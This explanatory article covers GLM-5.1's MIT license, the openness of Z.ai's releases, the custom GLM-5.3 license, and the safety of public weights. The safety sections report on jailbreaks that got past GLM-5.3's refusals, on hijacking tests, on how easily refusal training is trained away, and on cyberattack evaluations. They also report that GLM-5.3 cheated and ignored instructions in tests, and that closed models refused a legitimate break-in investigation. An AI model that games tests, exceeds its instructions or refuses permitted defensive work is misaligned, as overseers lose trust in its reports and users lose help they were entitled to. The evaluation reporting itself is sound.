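The standard MIT license has 171 words, according to *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a lawyer's commentary for programmers. GLM-5.1 comes with the standard text and the line "Copyright (c) 2026 Zhipu AI".

| Words in the license | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge" | Gives the permission immediately instead of promising it |
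| "to any person obtaining a copy" | Includes competitors and people who got the files from someone else |
| "to deal in the Software without restriction" | Allows any use; the examples that follow include copying, modifying and selling |
| "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions" | Requires the copyright line and the permission to stay with the files |
| "without warranty of any kind" | Z.ai doesn't promise that the model works, suits a purpose or is free of other people's rights |
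| "In no event shall the authors or copyright holders be liable" | Users can't claim damages from Z.ai |

The license has no list of forbidden uses. Someone who leaves out the notice loses the permission and, at least in theory, risks a copyright lawsuit.

The terms in the last two rows mean that if GLM-5.1 deletes a company's customer database during an eight-hour session, the company bears the loss. But courts interpret such limits on liability narrowly and have sometimes refused to enforce them against consumers.

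The license defines "Software" as software and its documentation, and doesn't mention weights. But Z.ai clearly meant it to cover the weights, since it put the license in the same folder as them and labeled the model "mit".

### Three uses by companies

A company can sell access to GLM-5.1 and keep all the revenue. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it probably doesn't have to show customers the license notice, because they receive answers rather than copies of the model. The license doesn't mention trademarks, so it doesn't clearly permit using Z.ai's logo in advertising.

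A company can also fine-tune the model, for example on its own payroll software, and keep the result secret or sell the new weights on its own terms. Hugging Face's summary, *MIT License*, confirms that modified versions don't have to come with source code. The original notice has to stay in the files. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License, could require the company to share its modified version on the same terms.

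The MIT license also doesn't restrict training another model on GLM-5.1's outputs, because it covers copies of the software and not the text that the software generates. The new model would contain none of Z.ai's weights, so it wouldn't need to include the license's copyright notice. Developers of closed models often prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models. A company that gets outputs from Z.ai's paid service instead of its own copy of GLM-5.1 must follow that service's terms, which are separate from the MIT license.

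In all three cases, someone else may have rights that Z.ai can't give away. If GLM-5.1 reproduces a long passage of copyrighted code, the MIT license doesn't make that passage free to use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that rights in training data can persist even when the weights have a permissive license. Z.ai hasn't listed the sources of its training data, so users can't estimate this risk well.

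### Copyright, patents and withdrawal

The MIT license is mainly a copyright license, but copyright may not protect model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that it probably doesn't under American law, because copyright requires a human author and an algorithm sets the weights. Even if the developers counted as authors, the weights are probably functional, and copyright doesn't protect functional things. No court has settled the matter.

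Whether copyright protects the weights matters little to GLM-5.1's users. If it does, the license permits nearly everything. If it doesn't, people may not need the license to copy the weights, and Z.ai couldn't use copyright law to enforce the notice condition. The uncertainty matters much more for more restrictive licenses.

Patents are a bigger gap. *The MIT License, Line by Line* considers it unclear whether the license covers them. The word "use" suggests that it does, because using an invention without permission infringes a patent, but the permission comes from the copyright holder and most of the other terms point to copyright alone. Apache 2.0, another common permissive license, has a separate patent clause. Neither license could give permission for patents that belong to anyone other than the licensor, such as any that DeepSeek may hold on the attention methods in GLM-5.1.

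The license has no end date and no clause that lets Z.ai cancel it. Whether Z.ai could still withdraw the permission depends partly on whether public licenses are contracts or one-sided permissions, which is an old debate. A contract would bind Z.ai, while a one-sided permission might be easier to revoke, though a company that had built a product on the model could argue that it had relied on Z.ai's promise.

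Withdrawal would be very hard in practice because Z.ai couldn't erase the copies on other people's servers, though it could delete its own pages and choose different terms for later models. A company that depends on GLM-5.1 should keep the license file with the weights and a record of when it downloaded them.

### Terms that hosts add

People who use GLM-5.1 through another company may have to accept terms beyond the MIT license. NVIDIA (2026) applies its API trial terms to its hosted version and the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement to use of the model. It lists the MIT license only under "additional information". NVIDIA also limits input to 131,072 tokens, about two-thirds of the model's full context window. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* applies similar terms to downloads of a later model that Z.ai released under the MIT license.

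NVIDIA can set conditions for its own servers and for the software it adds, but it can't cancel the MIT license that Z.ai gave everyone. Anyone who wants only the MIT terms can download the original files from Z.ai's page.

### What Z.ai released

| Item | Public? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Yes | On Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope |
| Configuration and tokenizer | Yes | Also the template that formats conversations |
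| Code for running the model | Yes | Five open-source programs support it |
| Reinforcement learning framework | Yes | Slime, without all the tasks and reward programs used for GLM-5.1 |
| Code for filtering data and pre-training | No | The GLM-5 report describes the methods |
| Training data | No | No full list of sources either |
| Technical report | For GLM-5 only | GLM-5.1 has a blog post and a model card |
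| Training hardware | No | Neither the type nor the number of chips |

A developer who downloads slime still has to supply the coding tasks, tests and settings.

Z.ai's earlier and later releases have similar gaps. The *GLM* entry in the OSAI Index, a European index of AI openness, reports an MIT license, downloadable weights and some code for GLM-4.5, but no documented data sources. The model card for *GLM-5.3*, released four months after GLM-5.1, still lists the GLM-5 report as the paper to cite.

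### Open weights or open source?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Developers also have to provide what others would need to modify it properly:

| Requirement | Does GLM-5.1 meet it? |
|---|---|
| The parameters, on approved terms | Yes |
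| The complete code for processing the data, training the model and running it | Only in part |
| Enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | No |

GLM-5.1 therefore isn't open source AI by this definition. The weights alone don't qualify as open source either, because the same requirements apply to them.

According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the definition lets developers withhold data that they can't legally share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. Z.ai could meet the data requirement without republishing copyrighted web pages, but it would have to describe all the data, say where to get the public and purchasable parts, and release its filtering code.

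The initiative's volunteers found that several models met the definition, including OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Pythia from EleutherAI. Mistral's Mixtral didn't, even though its weights also had a permissive license. The initiative doesn't certify individual models.

Some critics consider the definition too strict. According to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes good management of open source software, these critics argue that developers evidently don't need the training code to modify a model, since they have made thousands of new versions of Meta's Llama models without it. They also argue that none of the leading commercial releases met the definition, which suggests that it has little to do with the models people use. Other critics think the definition is too lenient because it lets developers withhold data.

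The argument for open weights is convincing for a company that wants to run or adapt GLM-5.1. The weights are the best starting point for fine-tuning, and even with all the code and data, repeating the pre-training would take millions of chip-hours. But modifying a model this large is also difficult for most people. At one point, Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3, which is the same size, listed 37 versions that had been quantized to make the model smaller, but only three that had been fine-tuned to change what it does.

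Checking Z.ai's claims requires more than the open weights. With a full list of training data sources, a researcher could look for SWE-Bench Pro's public answers in the data without retraining the model. The full training code would probably also show whether Z.ai had written it for Nvidia or Ascend chips. The dispute about the chips has lasted partly because Z.ai released the weights but not the full code and data used to train them.

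### Why Z.ai gives the weights away

Z.ai doesn't charge people to download GLM-5.1 and earns money from related services instead. Its announcement of a later open model, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, puts the link to the weights directly above links to its paid API and its coding subscription. Z.ai's documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash* begins with an advertisement for the same subscription.

When GLM-5.1 came out, the largest coding plan cost $216 a quarter, or $72 a month, according to VentureBeat. Renting a server that can run the model costs many times more. The free weights attract attention and encourage other developers to support the model in their tools, but most people who want to try it still pay someone to run it.

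VentureBeat likewise says Z.ai releases open models to build goodwill and reach among developers. Lou, a leader at Z.ai, gave another reason on X, saying that GLM-5.1's long working sessions were something "the open-source community can verify with their own hands". This is an advantage over a closed model, but users still can't verify how Z.ai trained it.

Open weights also help Z.ai with foreign customers who don't want to send their code to a Chinese company, especially one on the US Entity List. Those customers can run the model on their own servers, where Z.ai can't cut off their access. gentic.news, citing the Chinese technology outlet Pandaily, reports that Z.ai presented the MIT release of GLM-5.2 as a response to US export restrictions on Anthropic's models. The account is secondhand, but the motive is plausible.

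In March 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5 Turbo, a faster model for agents that use tools, without publishing its weights. Z.ai said it would use what it had learned from Turbo in later open models, but didn't promise to release Turbo's weights.

The MIT license lets other companies host GLM-5.1 and charge less than Z.ai does, without paying Z.ai anything. A large cloud company would be especially hard for Z.ai to compete with because it already has the chips and the customers.

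### The licenses of later models

| Model | License | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | The company's own | Registration before commercial use |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | MIT | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | Security review for some large companies |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | None |

The entry for GLM-4 comes from a summary by canirunaimodel, a website that helps people choose models.

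GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash are easy to confuse because both came out in August 2026. Hugging Face (2026) lists GLM-5.3's license as "other", named "glm-5.3". Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, after a delay for a safety evaluation.

The license file for GLM-5.3 follows the MIT text almost word for word, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article from an Italian technology company. It adds explicit rights to deploy and fine-tune the model and expands the definition of "Software" to include the weights. It also adds one condition, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote in full. The condition applies to a company if both of these are true:

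- The company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business. This means giving others access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
- The company and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in combined revenue over any 12 consecutive months.

Such a company must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 for any commercial purpose. The limit counts all revenue, not just AI revenue. The definition of "Model as a Service" excludes finished products with the model built into particular features, and services that only pass requests to another host.

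| Invented example | Does it need a review? |
|---|---|
| A startup with $50 million in revenue and no large affiliates sells access to GLM-5.3 | No |
| A carmaker with $100 billion in revenue and no model-hosting business gives the model to its engineers | No |
| A cloud company with $100 billion in revenue hosts models for customers | Yes, even for its own commercial use |
| A small host is partly owned by that cloud company | Unclear |

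The last case is unclear because the English license doesn't define "affiliates". Brand and Lambert point out that the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines. They think the uncertainty could discourage companies from using the model. noze considers the clause harmless for any European company of normal size. That is right for most users, but it overlooks small companies with large shareholders.

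GLM-5.3 also isn't open source even by the older definition for software, because the clause requires some companies to get Z.ai's approval. The clause could be hard to enforce. If copyright doesn't protect weights, Z.ai would have to rely on contract law, and Hugging Face lets people download GLM-5.3 without first clicking to accept the license. Large public companies would probably still ask for the review or choose another model rather than risk a lawsuit. They could also do their own post-training on GLM-5.2, which has the same base model and an MIT license.

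Other leading Chinese developers have added stricter conditions. According to Brand and Lambert, the license for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 requires a commercial agreement from companies that sell inference or fine-tuning. The MiniMax M3 license requires one from companies above a revenue limit and also prohibits certain uses. Alibaba released the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 model under a custom license. Google and Meta switched to the more permissive Apache 2.0 license in 2026, though Meta's Llama models had been a well-known example of custom licensing.

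These changes partly reverse a trend from 2025, when many Chinese developers chose MIT or Apache 2.0 after DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT license. A likely reason is that the best Chinese models are now valuable enough for cloud companies to sell in competition with their developers. Permissive licenses are still the most common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found them on 61.4 percent of 500 leading open models, including 223 with Apache 2.0 and 63 with MIT.

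## What happens to safety once the weights are public?

When Z.ai published GLM-5.1's weights, it gave up the ability to monitor how people use the model, cut off their access, or correct the copies they already have. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. But the release also gave security teams, researchers and companies a capable model that nobody can take away from them. GLM-5.1 was about as good at hacking as the closed models then on sale, and much better than GLM-5. Yet Z.ai seems to have published no safety tests for it.

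### What a developer gives up

If a customer of a closed model asks it to break into a hospital's network, an automated filter may block the request, and the developer can close the customer's account. The developer can also fix the filter for everyone if customers find a wording that gets past it, and can withdraw the model if it turns out to be too dangerous.

None of these options works for a copy of GLM-5.1 on someone else's server. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer loses these options permanently, because people can copy the files, share them and run them without monitoring. Z.ai can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

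A model learns to refuse harmful requests in post-training, and this behavior is stored in its parameters, so people who can change the parameters can undo it. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) likewise reports that researchers have had little trouble retraining safe open models to comply with harmful requests. A test of how often an open model refuses therefore shows how the original files behave, not what a determined user can get by modifying them.

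### What Z.ai promised and what it published

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of 16 companies that signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before releasing them and to define thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to be open about how they applied it, except where details would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

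Z.ai's release documents for GLM-5.1 don't show that the company did any of this. The tests on the model card measure programming, reasoning and tool use, but not whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The result most relevant to safety is a 20-point gain on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws. Z.ai presented the gain as an achievement and announced no precautions. It doesn't appear to have published safety results for GLM-5 either. Z.ai may have run private tests, but the commitments also call for public evidence.

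The next release, GLM-5.2, was no better documented. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared its own results with Z.ai's and found that the company had reported nothing on cyberattack capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

### What outside testers found

The closest available government assessments are of GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It first gave the model 30 openly malicious requests, such as asking for help evading a company's defenses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to keep a model from refusing.

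CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and the model never refused. These tasks had no openly malicious purpose, so its refusals seem to depend largely on what users say they intend, which an attacker can leave out. The problem is hard to avoid because professional security testers make the same requests for good reasons.

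GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working. None of the 31 public attacks succeeded. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts than with other open models but fewer than with closed American models.

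AISI tested how well GLM-5.2 could carry out cyberattacks. One test simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Across all its tests, AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. AISI also said it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

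GLM-5.3 went further, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security research company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, violations also reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This is a risk even for well-meaning users, since a model that breaks the rules of a test may also exceed its permissions on a company's server. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

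### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai had anticipated this. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters (Baptista and Chen) that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

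According to GLM-5.3's model card, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai scaled up post-training. But Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The surprise seems to have been how much better the model became at turning those vulnerabilities into working attacks.

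Z.ai has said little about what the review covered. IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes the company describing two additional weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part. The model card gives no results, so outsiders can't tell which attacks the partners tried, what they found, or what result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

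Z.ai did describe its safeguards. It added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and limited the most sensitive functions to verified users. Most of these protect only Z.ai's own service:

| Safeguard | On Z.ai's service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | Works | Only if whoever runs the copy adds it |
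| Monitoring the model's work | Works | Only if whoever runs the copy adds it |
| Access for verified users only | Works | Doesn't apply |
| Trained refusals | Work | Work until someone trains them away |

Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The review doesn't seem to have made the model less capable. The model card released with the weights lists the same scores that Z.ai announced on 14 August, including 84.5 on CyberGym and 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, though Z.ai may not have repeated the tests after the review.

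The refusals also didn't hold up well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open models, but their finding is consistent with what CAISI saw in GLM-5.2.

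The clearest benefit of the two-week delay was that selected partners could use the model to find and repair flaws before everyone else had it. But companies often need more than two weeks to repair a flaw and get customers to install the update. Anthropic has kept its own most capable hacking models restricted to vetted organizations since April.

### The case for release

Defenders want open models partly because closed models can refuse to help them. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI agent after American closed models had refused to help, Axios reported. The safeguards on those models evidently failed to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it didn't need another company's permission.

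Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total are of critical or high severity. It also offers to scan open-source projects. Volunteers who maintain such projects often can't get into the restricted programs for closed models, and Z.ai argues that defensive tools shouldn't belong to a few large providers.

Open weights also help researchers. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without sending requests to Z.ai, and it reproduced two of the company's reported scores to check its own setup. Some safety research requires looking inside a model. AISI has a team that does this and counts such research among the benefits of open weights. A hospital or law firm can also run GLM-5.1 without sending its files to any AI company.

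Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told Newsroom America that the strongest argument for open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands. GLM-5.1 only partly supports this argument, because few organizations can afford the hardware to run it. But many hosting companies can, and they compete with one another.

### How much did GLM-5.1 add?

If equally capable models are already public, publishing a model that can hack does little harm and helps defenders little. Both the harm and the benefit depend on how far the model exceeds what people already have, so it matters which models it is compared with.

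When GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026, it added little to what closed models could already do. On CyberGym, it scored only slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested GLM-5.1 on ten scenarios based on flaws that Lebovic's team had discovered, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The flaws weren't public, so the model couldn't have memorized them. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 but did worse than the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

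But closed models have filters and account checks. For an attacker whom these would stop, GLM-5.1 should be compared with other open models, and it was a large step up from earlier ones. Its CyberGym score was far above GLM-5's, and Lebovic found that an earlier open model, the large Qwen 3.5, did far worse than its successors on his scenarios. Within weeks, though, GLM-5.1 was not the only strong open model. By 24 April, Lebovic had found that a small Qwen 3.6 model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

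GLM-5.1 was probably not capable of the most serious attacks on its own. Kimi K3, an open model released in July, scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2 (CAISI). But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average. GLM-5.1 was almost certainly weaker at these tasks than Kimi K3. ExploitBench uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, which is unusually well defended. Lebovic's results suggest that ordinary business software was a more realistic target for GLM-5.1.

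On this evidence, the release was probably defensible. It gave a useful assistant for attacking poorly protected systems to people whom closed models would have blocked, and it gave defenders the same help on their own servers. Before the release, Z.ai already had the CyberGym scores needed for much of this comparison. Publishing the comparison would have taken little effort and partly fulfilled the promise the company made in Seoul.

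If a developer using this test compares each model only with the last one made public, every step can look small while the total grows large. GLM-5.3 came out four months after GLM-5.1, and its ExploitBench score was more than twice that of GLM-5.2, so the case for releasing GLM-5.1 doesn't automatically apply to GLM-5.3.
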